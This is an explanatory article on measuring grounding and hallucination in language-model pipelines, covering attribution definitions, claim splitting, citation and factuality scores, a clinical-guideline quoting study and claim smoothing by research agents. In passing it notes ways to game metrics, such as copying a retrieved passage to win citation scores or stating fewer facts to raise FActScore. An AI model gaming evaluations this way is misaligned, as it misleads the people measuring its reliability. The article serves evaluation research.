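# Evaluating Grounding and Hallucination in Language-Model Pipelines by Comparing Constrained and Unconstrained Versions

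## What are grounding, hallucination and a constrained pipeline?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and much of what that writing contains reappears, imperfectly, in its answers. Chatbots, search summaries and legal research tools seldom consist of a model alone. Their developers add a prompt (the instructions and question the model receives), a format for the output, often a step that looks up documents, and sometimes a check on the output before anyone reads it. The model and these parts together form a pipeline, and the documents or records the pipeline receives or looks up are its evidence.

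Models sometimes state things that are false or that their evidence doesn't support, which is usually called hallucination. To reduce it, developers add rules and mechanisms that tie the output to the evidence. A pipeline with at least one of these constraints is a constrained pipeline. Developers can test whether a constraint works by giving the same questions to a version without it, the unconstrained baseline, and comparing the claims in the two sets of answers. A claim is one checkable statement within an answer.

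The most common way to give a model evidence is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe its two steps in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI research tools for lawyers. In retrieval, a search component picks a few relevant documents from a large collection, by keywords or by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. In generation, the model receives those documents and the question and writes its answer. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a RAG pipeline looks up the case in a legal database and puts the record into the prompt. A model that works closed-book gets no documents and has only what it learned in training, which may be little or nothing for an obscure case.

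Google's guide for website owners gives "grounding" as another name for RAG. For evaluation, the word has to mean something different, the degree to which the evidence supports the claims in a pipeline's output, because a pipeline can retrieve ten documents and still produce a sentence that none of them supports.

### Grounding and factuality

Factuality is the degree to which claims are true of the world, whatever the evidence contains. An invented example shows how it differs from grounding. Suppose the evidence is a short, accurate report that says only that a clinical trial enrolled 240 patients and that 12 of them had side effects. The trial took place in Norway, but the report doesn't mention this. A pipeline answers a question about the trial with four claims.

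| Claim | Relation to the evidence | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 240 patients | Stated | Yes | Yes |
| 5% of the patients had side effects | Derived (12 ÷ 240 = 0.05) | Yes | Yes |
| 20 patients had side effects | Contradicted | No | No |
| The trial took place in Norway | Absent | No | Yes |

The last claim is true, but a reader who has only the report cannot distinguish it from the false claim "the trial took place in Sweden". A measure of grounding therefore has to treat the two alike, which will seem harsh on the true claim to anyone who knows where the trial took place.

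If a clerk mistyped the figure in the report and 21 patients actually had side effects, the claim "12 patients had side effects" is still supported, but it is false. The derived figure of 5% is also wrong, since the true rate is 8.75%. If a model ignored the report and gave 21 because it had learned that figure in training, its answer would be factual but ungrounded.

The legal study found a similar example in Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis. The tool linked to a real case that no court had overturned, and took from it a description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court has since overruled. The source did contain the description, but the answer was wrong as a statement of current law.

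Other real answers fall into much the same classes as the invented ones. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the AI-written summaries above Google's search results into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its summary cited. One summary said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, which the cited pages contradicted by describing a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another listed AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella festival, a claim classed as absent because no cited page mentioned AXS. Absent claims made up 7.0% of the total and contradicted claims 2.7%. Some of the absent claims may have had support that the researchers could not see, because they left out social media pages and could read only the visible part of paywalled pages. The researchers also needed a class that the trial example lacks, for claims on which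 the cited sources disagreed with each other, such as when two sources gave different release years for the same film. Such conflicts accounted for 1.4% of claims.

The same study scored the credibility of the cited websites and found almost no correlation with whether the pages supported the claims (r ≈ 0.045). Whether a claim is supported is also separate from whether it is true. The Decoder reported that the AI startup Oumi found Google's summaries became more accurate when the company moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

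Models also differ in the two abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had models answer some tasks from a supplied document and separate factual questions closed-book. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% with the document and 57.1% closed-book, whereas Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% and 30.7%. A model's two scores cannot be compared with each other, because the closed-book questions were ones that five other models had all failed, but the reversal in rank between the two models is still informative. The document score also reflects more than grounding, since a response that dodged the user's request counted as a failure even if the document fully supported it.

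### The "according to" test

The idea that a claim is supported if a reader could infer it from the evidence alone has a formal ancestor. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined when a statement is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. In the simplest case there is a sentence *s*, a time *t* at which someone interprets it, and a set *P* of passages from some larger collection. The sentence is AIS if two conditions hold:

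1. The system provides *P* along with *s*.
2. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*.

The time matters for sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which become true only at a certain date. The sentence must also make sense on its own, and sentences in real answers often do not. If a user asks how many patients had side effects and the pipeline replies "12", the reply can't be tested until someone expands it to "12 patients in the trial had side effects". Rashkin and colleagues call this expanded paraphrase an explicature, a term from linguistics, and the full definition applies the test to it. A reply too garbled or ambiguous to have an explicature cannot be AIS.

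In the trial example, "According to the report, the trial enrolled 240 patients" passes. "According to the report, 5% of the patients had side effects" also passes, because the definition allows inference, including arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that contains Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, from which a reader can work out that he was 25 when the album came out. "According to the report, the trial took place in Norway" fails, even if the trial did take place there.

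How much inference to allow is less settled than the trial example suggests. Another of their illustrations pairs a passage giving the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) with the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Two careful people could disagree about whether that claim is derived or absent. The same disagreement would arise over the trial report if a pipeline wrote that side effects were "rare", since 12 patients in 240 is rare by some standards and common by others.

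Human annotators follow fairly strict instructions. They first judge whether they can understand the output before seeing the source, so that they don't use the source to fill in what the output left vague. They then judge whether the source supports all the information in the output. The whole output fails if even one detail is unsupported or if the wording misleads by leaving out important context.

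Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge truth. They treat the source as the reference and leave its quality to separate measures, so the mistyped report passes their test. They also require the source to support the answer, not just share its subject. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, warn that evaluators routinely confuse whether a passage is relevant to an answer with whether it supports the answer. For example, "20 patients had side effects" is on the same topic as the report and shares nearly all its words with it, but the report does not support it.

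### What counts as a hallucination

In its broadest sense, a hallucination is a claim stated as fact that is false or that the evidence does not support. Individual studies use narrower definitions that conflict with one another. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word's history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the original sentence. In summarization, it came to cover anything the source document does not support, even if true. Researchers then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source (the 20 patients), from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts (Norway). As models became more capable, researchers also began using the word for factual errors, with or without a source document.

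The meanings conflict in an example from the same paper. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

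Liu and colleagues propose to make the choice explicit. The evaluator specifies a reference world *W*, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources (not the *P* of the AIS definition). A function *T* then gives each claim *c*, for an input *x*, one of three values: true, false or unknown. If *C(y)* is the set of claims in an output *y*, the output contains a hallucination when

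∃ *c* ∈ *C(y)* such that *T*<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false.

Under this rule the Norway claim is never a hallucination, because its value is unknown when the reference world is the trial report and true when it is the real world. Under the older rule from summarization it is a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it wrongly asserts that a source supports it. By their definition, "The trial took place in Norway" would be incomplete without a citation and a hallucination if it cited the trial report. Their sense of "grounded" is also stricter than the one common in computer science, because the cited document must both support the answer and be good authority in the relevant jurisdiction.

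*Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (Menxhiqi and Marinova, 2026) tests a pipeline that recommends engineering software from a database of 82 verified tools. The paper counts any recommendation outside the database as a hallucination, so a program can do most of the checking by looking up each name. However, this definition also counts real, suitable products that the database lacks. Most of the off-list names that remained with all the constraints in place were real tools. The hallucination rates from this study and the legal study measure different things, so they should not be used to rank the two systems.

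### Kinds of constraint

A constrained pipeline may use one of the following or several at once:

- supplied evidence, e.g. the prompt contains the trial report above the user's question;
- an instruction to use only that evidence, e.g. "Answer from the report and from nothing else";
- a closed list of permitted names, e.g. the model may recommend only drugs that the hospital stocks;
- required citations or verbatim quotes, e.g. every figure must come with the sentence of the report that contains it;
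- a fixed output format, e.g. the model fills in two fields, "patients enrolled" and "patients with side effects";
- a checking step that removes claims, e.g. a second program deletes the sentence about Norway because it finds no support for it;
- a rule for abstaining, e.g. the model must answer "The report does not give this" if a user asks for the country.

These constraints act at different points. Supplied evidence changes the information available to the model. An instruction can tell the model not to use what it learned in training, but it doesn't remove that knowledge. One instruction that Cheng and colleagues used is "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context", and nothing in the software enforces it. The closed list in the engineering study is also only a request in the prompt: "You MUST ONLY recommend tools from the following verified database". A checking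 step can enforce the list, because a program can delete any off-list name the model writes. Menxhiqi and Marinova considered letting the model generate an answer without these constraints and filtering it afterwards, but they preferred constraints in the prompt, partly because filtering may mean generating the answer again. They argue that prompt constraints stop off-list names from appearing in the first place, but some appeared in their own tests.

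Unlike the other constraints in the list, a fixed format governs only the shape of the answer. Unless something else ties the content to the evidence, the model can fill the fields with anything. Menxhiqi and Marinova suspect that a required field for a tool's name pushes a model to supply one even when it has no basis for choosing. A format that allowed "not reported" as an entry would also serve as a rule for abstaining, but they leave open whether it would help.

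Constraints also overlap, which makes it harder to credit an improvement to any one of them. For example, the engineering pipeline supplies database records as evidence, and these records contain the names of the tools. A version with evidence but no closed list therefore still shows the model much of the list.

### Closed-book answers

The simplest unconstrained baseline is the model alone, answering closed-book. Such a model can be factual. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 1,000 short factual questions. On the closed-book questions of the FACTS Leaderboard in December 2025, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 76.4% correctly. Scoring such tests requires a reference answer but no document.

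The "according to" test for grounding, however, requires a *P*, and a closed-book model has received none. Under the AIS definition, all its answers fail the first condition, whether true or false. A user cannot compare an answer with the text the model learned from, and the model does not provide the passage behind a claim. That text could still be considered evidence, and some benchmarks do define hallucination relative to training data. If the model names a source from memory, an evaluator can check whether the source supports the claim, but not whether the claim came from it.

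The main difficulty in comparing the two versions is that only the constrained pipeline receives the evidence. Scoring the closed-book model's grounding as zero settles the result in advance. Scoring its answers against the evidence would penalize a true statement such as "the trial took place in Norway", even though the model never saw the report and wasn't told to keep to it. Scoring both versions on truth alone is fair to the closed-book model, but it no longer measures what most of the constraints are for. The problem is plainest in the engineering study, where the unconstrained baseline recommended tools without seeing the list of 82. Its hallucination rate therefore partly reflects the fact that the model could not know which names were on the list.

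## How is a claim checked against its evidence?

In most evaluations, the evaluator splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, finds the relevant evidence, decides whether that evidence supports the claim, and then combines the verdicts into a score. Every step involves choices, and the scores of two pipelines are comparable only if the evaluator made the same choices for both.

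The invented trial report can serve again as an example. Suppose a retrieval step delivers it in three passages:

1. The trial enrolled 240 patients.
2. Twelve of the patients had side effects.
3. Patients took one tablet a day for six weeks.

A pipeline answers in three sentences and cites the passages by number:

> The trial enrolled 240 patients, and 5% of them had side effects (1, 2, 3). It took place in Norway, and patients took one tablet a day (3). Treatment lasted six weeks.

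### Splitting the answer and restoring context

The simplest unit to check is the sentence, because a program can find sentence boundaries without judging content. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used it in ALCE, their benchmark for answers with citations, in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They had noticed that almost every sentence a model wrote contained information that needed a source.

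But a sentence can be partly right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. The trial answer has three sentences but five atomic facts: 240 patients, 5% with side effects, Norway, one tablet a day and six weeks.

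Other evaluators label whole responses or mark the hallucinated text, which may be a word, a name or a sentence. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination-detection benchmarks, warns that results for marked text mean little unless the unit being marked is stated.

Splitting often removes context that a claim needs for the "according to" test, so "It took place in Norway" has to become "The trial took place in Norway". *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares how earlier methods handle this. SAFE replaces pronouns and phrases such as "the company" with names, whereas VeriScore keeps the times and places that limit a claim. The paper's own example is a population of 64.5 million for France, which is the figure for 2026 and excludes the overseas departments. Without those limits, a checker could reject the figure because a source counts the overseas departments, or accept it for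 the wrong year.

Sometimes the context needed to judge a claim is in the question. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge 2,524 pieces of medical answers twice, once as general medical statements and once as statements about the patient in the question. The two verdicts differed for 124 pieces (4.9%), for example when a recommendation was reasonable in general but wrong for that patient. In one of their set-ups, the judge also sees the question and the full answer but is told to use them only to interpret the claim. Without that instruction, the judge could accept a claim because the answer repeats it elsewhere.

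### Finding the evidence and deciding on support

An evaluator can check a claim against the passages it cites, against everything the pipeline received, or against a separate reference collection. The choice can change the result. For example, "Treatment lasted six weeks" has no citation, so it fails a citation check, but it passes a grounding check because passage 3 of the pipeline's input supports it.

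A supported claim can be marked as unsupported if the search for evidence is too narrow. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia, then re-examined 30 claims by Perplexity AI, a search-based chatbot, that annotators had marked as unsupported. The annotators were wrong about three of them. One of the three said that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which is confirmed on Wikipedia's page about the newspaper but not on its page about Arbore.

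Splitting a claim also means matching each part with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases a checker catches with how often it is right when it flags one. On one dataset, splitting raised F1 by 0.0625 when each part came with evidence selected for it. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, F1 barely changed on that dataset and fell by 0.0672 on another. *MiniCheck* (2024) had already found that splitting claims into two to four parts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy as a checker, although the number of checks rose accordingly.

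Many evaluators use an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, to decide whether the evidence supports a claim. The model takes a premise (the evidence) and a hypothesis (the claim) and outputs 1 if the hypothesis follows from the premise and 0 otherwise. More recent studies often prompt a general language model instead, which can also return verdicts such as "partially supported". Both kinds of model make mistakes, so evaluators compare a sample of the verdicts with human ones.

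If a pipeline has to quote its evidence, a program can also search the source for the quoted words. This exact-quote check takes little compute, gives the same result every time and catches invented quotations, but it doesn't test whether a quotation supports the claim. For example, a pipeline could write "The trial took place in Norway" and attach an exact copy of passage 3. The claim would pass the exact-quote check but fail the entailment check.

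Calculated figures cause the opposite difficulty, because the 5% in the trial answer follows from the evidence but appears nowhere in it. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, argue that a reader must be able to rerun the calculation behind such a claim. Their system for data analysis links each numerical claim to the program variable that holds the number, and that variable to the raw data. The link proves where the number came from, but the system could still describe the number wrongly, for example by reporting a count of patients with side effects as a count of deaths.

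### Citation recall, citation precision and the supported share

ALCE's two citation scores and FActScore's supported share are the origins of much current practice. For ALCE, let an answer contain statements *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>n</sub>*, and let *C<sub>i</sub>* be the set of passages that statement *s<sub>i</sub>* cites. The entailment model φ(premise, hypothesis) returns 1 or 0. Then

recall(*s<sub>i</sub>*) = 1 if *C<sub>i</sub>* is not empty and φ(*C<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>i</sub>*) = 1; otherwise 0.

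The model reads all the passages in *C<sub>i</sub>* joined together. Citation recall for the answer is the average over its statements.

Citation precision looks for padding. A citation *c* in *C<sub>i</sub>* is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support it without *c*:

φ(*c*, *s<sub>i</sub>*) = 0 and φ(*C<sub>i</sub>* \ {*c*}, *s<sub>i</sub>*) = 1.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is the average score over all citations in the answer.

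FActScore ignores citations. Let *A<sub>y</sub>* be the list of atomic facts in an answer *y*, and let *K* be a source of knowledge that the evaluator chooses, such as Wikipedia or the passages in the prompt. The score of an answer is

*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A<sub>y</sub>* that *K* supports) / |*A<sub>y</sub>*|,

and a model's score is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. With the three passages as *K*, the trial answer scores as follows.

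| Sentence | Citation recall | Score of each citation | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 patients; 5% with side effects (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Norway; one tablet a day (3) | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Six weeks (no citation) | 0 | none | 1 of 1 |
| **Whole answer** | **1/3 = 33%** | **2/4 = 50%** | **4/5 = 80%** |

Neither passage 1 nor passage 3 supports the whole first sentence alone. Passage 3 is irrelevant because passages 1 and 2 suffice without it, but passage 1 counts because it is the only cited source for the figure of 240. In the second sentence, passage 3 supports the part about tablets, but the part about Norway is unsupported, so the whole sentence fails and the citation scores 0.

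Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support. If the first sentence cited passage 1 and an abstract that contained both figures, passage 1 would count as irrelevant even though it supports half the sentence.

ALCE also tested a shortcut that copies the top retrieved passage as the answer and cites that passage. The shortcut earned almost perfect citation scores, which is why ALCE measures fluency and correctness as well. A model can similarly raise its FActScore by stating fewer facts or declining the hard questions. FActScore also assumes that all facts matter equally, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

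### How the size of the unit changes the score

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger split a short text about France in several ways. The text says that France is in Europe and gives its population for a particular year, excluding overseas departments. If only the year were wrong, the share of supported units would depend on how the text was split.

| Method of splitting | Units | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
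| None (whole text) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Sentences that keep their limits (VeriScore) | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Subject–relation–object triples (RefChecker) | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Basic facts with separately scored limits (TriQua) | 4 | 3 | 75% |

TriQua also removes duplicate pieces of information before counting, because they can distort the share that is supported. For example, a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there contains three pieces of information, but TriQua's splitting step may attach the club to each trophy and so produce four. If the club were wrong, the supported share would be 50% with the duplicate and 67% without it.

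Iqbal and colleagues examined the effect of unit size using real medical answers. They took 276 answers that an earlier project had divided into 5,755 atomic claims and regrouped the claims into 2,524 "snippets" of related clauses. This reduced the average answer from about 21 units to about 9, so a single false unit would make up 11% of the answer's units instead of 5%. Of the snippets, 13.6% were false as general medical statements. If each false snippet contained just one false atomic claim, only about 6% of the atomic claims in the same answers would be false.

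The larger units can also catch errors that the smaller ones miss. In "A because B", A and B may both be true while the causal link is false, and splitting the sentence into "A" and "B" removes the link. Iqbal and colleagues therefore kept causal chains together, along with lists that make sense only as a set and conclusions with their premises. They left other facts separate, including isolated false claims among true ones, which a judge might overlook in a larger unit. Across three datasets, the larger units preserved or improved the detection of false claims and needed 24–73% fewer calls to the judge. The gains were greatest for long answers.

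When two pipelines are compared, the splitter has to treat both styles of output alike, though no single unit is right for every comparison. A constrained pipeline that fills in fields may yield units of very different sizes from those of a baseline that writes long paragraphs.

### Three ways to count failures

Once every claim has a verdict, an evaluator can report:

- the share of claims that fail;
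- the share of answers with at least one failed claim;
- the average number of failed claims per answer.

Suppose each claim fails with probability *u*, independently of the others. An answer of *n* claims then contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and has *nu* failures on average. Even when *u* is 5% throughout, a long answer is much more likely to contain a failure than a short one, and has more failures on average.

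| Claims per answer | Share of claims that fail | Share of answers with a failure | Failures per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 14.3% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 0.5 |
| 35 | 5% | 83.4% | 1.75 |

The last row is realistic, since ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study averaged 34.7 facts. A constraint that only shortened answers from 35 claims to 10 would halve the share of answers with a failure without making any claim more reliable. That may still be an improvement for a user who acts on the whole answer, but an instruction to be brief could have had the same effect.

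Real failures are not independent. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography failed more often, partly because errors led to further errors. When failures cluster in the same answers, fewer answers are affected. With ten claims per answer and *u* = 5%, the share of answers affected could be as low as 5%, if every bad answer were wrong throughout, or as high as 50%, if no answer contained more than one failure. The formula therefore shows roughly how length affects that share, but it can't replace a count of the affected answers.

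The share of supported claims can be calculated by averaging the scores of individual answers, as FActScore does, or by pooling the claims from all answers, which gives long answers more weight. If one answer has two supported claims out of two and another has four out of eight, averaging gives 75% and pooling gives 60%.

Neither version reflects how much each claim matters. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) shows that when an answer gets its main point wrong, its supported share starts low but rises as the answer adds correct details.

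Human labels for whole answers don't reliably give the share of answers with at least one failure. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) compared human labels for whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than they tracked the strict rule for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. Zhang, Feng and Zhou also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and confirmed 61 as unfaithful.

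### Fourteen models quoting clinical guidelines

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran most of these checks one after another on the same claims to find out whether a clinician could verify an answer from the quotations beside it, without opening the source. Their evidence was four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each of 74 subsections, GPT-4o mini wrote a request for a fact, a short patient case and a question about how to discuss the matter with a patient, which gave 222 questions in total.

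DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models received the same selection, so differences between the models can't come from retrieval. The prompt told each model to answer from these sections in two or three short sentences, and to follow each clinical claim with a marker containing a section's identifier and a short verbatim quote. It also told the models to state when they found no support.

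The checks then ran in stages:

1. A program removed the citation markers and split the rest into sentences, and DeepSeek V4 Flash picked out those that made a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether a citation covered each claim. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. A program searched the cited section for the quote, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis in the middle.
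4. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotes that passed supported the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it. It saw the question, the claim and the quotes, but not the rest of the guideline.

Each percentage below is a share of all the claims the model made. The last column also counts the claims for which a later search found the missing support.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verified quote | Quotes fully support it | Supported after search |
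|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims. For 645 of them (98.0%), the model gave at least one quote that appears in the cited section. This measures whether the model copied accurately, so a quote on a different subject would have counted. The quotes supported every point of 244 claims (37.1%) and part of nearly all the others. For example, the model recommended that a pregnant patient take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, and the quote supported the drug, dose and purpose but did not mention the week.

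To get the 85.1%, Zhang and colleagues took the 345 partially supported claims that added something the quotes did not contain. DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had received and found the missing support for 316 of them. Adding these to the 244 gives 560 of 658. Of the three figures, this one is the closest to grounding, because it concerns what the evidence contains rather than what Claude Opus 5 quoted. It is also less secure, because a program confirmed that the recovered passages exist, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash judged that they completed the support. The search left out claims without a verified quote and claims that overstated a point in the quote, so any support for those was not counted. It also could not show that Claude Opus 5 had relied on the passages it found.

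The model mostly stated things that were in its evidence but quoted too little of it. Seen alone, the 98.0% would make the answers look almost completely verified, and the 37.1% might suggest that most were made up. If each answer has about three claims and claims fail independently, a rate of 37.1% would leave only about 5% of answers fully supported by their quotes, and GPT-5 mini's rate of 78.3% would leave just under half.

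Long sentences account for part of the gap between models. Just over half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more. The quotes fully supported 28.1% of these long claims, compared with 59.3% of its claims under 25 words. But GPT-5.4 did better at both lengths, with 72.1% of its long claims and 81.0% of its short ones fully supported.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. The original prompt asked for a "short" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5's rate of full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. The original score was low partly because the model followed the request for brevity and partly by chance, since two repeat runs with the original prompt gave 43.4% and 43.2%.

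The rules for the early stages had large effects on the weaker models. GPT-4.1 mini often put all its citations at the end of the answer. Letting a citation cover the three preceding claims instead of one raised GPT-4.1 mini's coverage from 49.6% to 83.5%, but barely changed Claude Opus 5's. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote quotations into its prose, and the filter accepted only 345 of its 792 sentences as claims.

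All fourteen pipelines worked under the same constraints, so the study compares models and does not measure the effect of the constraints. The questions were also favorable, because each had an answer somewhere in the guidelines.

### Claims stated more strongly than their evidence

The quotes in the clinical study sometimes left things out, and sometimes made the same point as the claim but less firmly. The judge put 40 of Claude Opus 5's claims in the second group, which covers changes such as "may consider" becoming "should". A yes-or-no verdict must mark such a claim either as supported, which hides the exaggeration, or as unsupported, which equates it with an invented claim.

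The problem grows when a pipeline draws one conclusion from many documents. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) study systems that search the web and write long reports. They call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader as a whole than the evidence warrants.

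One report concluded that generating images as a series of tokens, as language models do with text, looked more promising than an approach built on Stable Diffusion, a different kind of image generator. It cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, Emu3 beats a version of Stable Diffusion in human ratings but does worse on an automatic benchmark. An entailment model given only the human ratings could reasonably return "supported". The check would miss the benchmark result because it doesn't include a search for evidence against the claim.

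The authors' method, SmoothScore, adds that search. A language model extracts a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their qualifications intact. One prompt then collects supporting evidence from the full text of every document the report cites, and another collects evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. After the evidence has been grouped by topic, a judge scores the claim by the smallest repair that would make it faithful:

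| Score | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat and leave the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues scored seven systems on 125 questions from four benchmarks. On the largest benchmark, which had 65 questions, 29% of GPT-5.6 Luna's conclusions scored 3 or higher, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Most systems rarely scored 5, the score for a conclusion with no basis in the evidence, so a test that looked only for such conclusions would have found few problems.

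These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Two authors scored 73 claims themselves and gave the same score 58% of the time. The judge matched one of them 56% of the time, and of the claims the judge scored 3 or higher, that author agreed on 62%. Two other language models gave higher scores but ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order, so the ranking is better established than the percentages.

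GPT-5.6 Luna's search tool returned only short extracts, and Luna opened just 19% of the documents it cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In a controlled comparison on 61 questions, both models wrote their reports again with the full text of the documents they had cited and no web search, with an added instruction to match conclusions to the evidence, or with both. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or higher.

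| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instruction | 12% | 25% |

The reports with both changes were longer than the originals, so the models did not improve their scores by writing less. One pair of reports covered how a learning system can keep old knowledge while acquiring new knowledge. The original said that protection for important parameters should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", and it scored 4 because the cited documents also contained evidence that freezing works. The new version listed freezing and softer methods as options and scored 1.

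## What should the constrained pipeline be compared with?

The word "unconstrained" can describe several baselines. Suppose a pipeline retrieves passages from a trial report and tells the model to answer only from them. If a developer removes both the passages and the instruction, the model answers closed-book, and comparing it with the pipeline measures the effect of the whole design. If the developer removes only the instruction, the model still has the passages but may add to them from memory, and the comparison measures the effect of the instruction.

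### Six arms and their differences

Three more arms help explain why a difference appears. The constraint in this table is the instruction to answer only from the supplied passages, but any other constraint could replace it.

| Arm | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question |
| Evidence only | The question and the retrieved passages |
| Evidence and constraint | The question, the retrieved passages and the constraint |
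| Constraint only | The question, the constraint and a note that no passages are available |
| Irrelevant evidence and constraint | The question, the constraint and passages on another subject |
| Hand-picked evidence and constraint | The question, the constraint and passages that a person chose because they contain the answer |

The next table gives the meaning of the change in score from one arm to another.

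| From | To | What the change estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Evidence only | What the passages add when the model may also use its memory |
| Evidence only | Evidence and constraint | What the constraint changes when the evidence stays the same |
| Closed-book | Evidence and constraint | The combined effect of the passages and the constraint |
| Closed-book | Constraint only | How far the constraint stops the model from using its memory |
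| Constraint only | Evidence and constraint | What the passages add under the constraint |
| Constraint only | Irrelevant evidence and constraint | Whether off-topic text does harm in itself |
| Irrelevant evidence and constraint | Evidence and constraint | What relevance adds when the prompts are of similar length |
| Evidence and constraint | Hand-picked evidence and constraint | What imperfect retrieval costs |
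| Constraint only | Hand-picked evidence and constraint | The gain available from good evidence |

Most of the remaining pairs differ in both the evidence and the constraint, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to either one alone. Comparing the closed-book model with the full pipeline has the same problem, but a developer choosing between the two still needs that comparison.

Giving a model hand-picked evidence, often called "gold" or "oracle" evidence, helps separate failures to find the answer from failures to use it. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, gave models the Wikipedia page that its annotators had used. Every model did much better than it had closed-book (without the page), so most of the closed-book failures came from missing knowledge. Some errors in assembling the list remained, especially in small models. Gemma 4 31B scored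 lower than GPT-5.4 mini closed-book but higher when both had the page.

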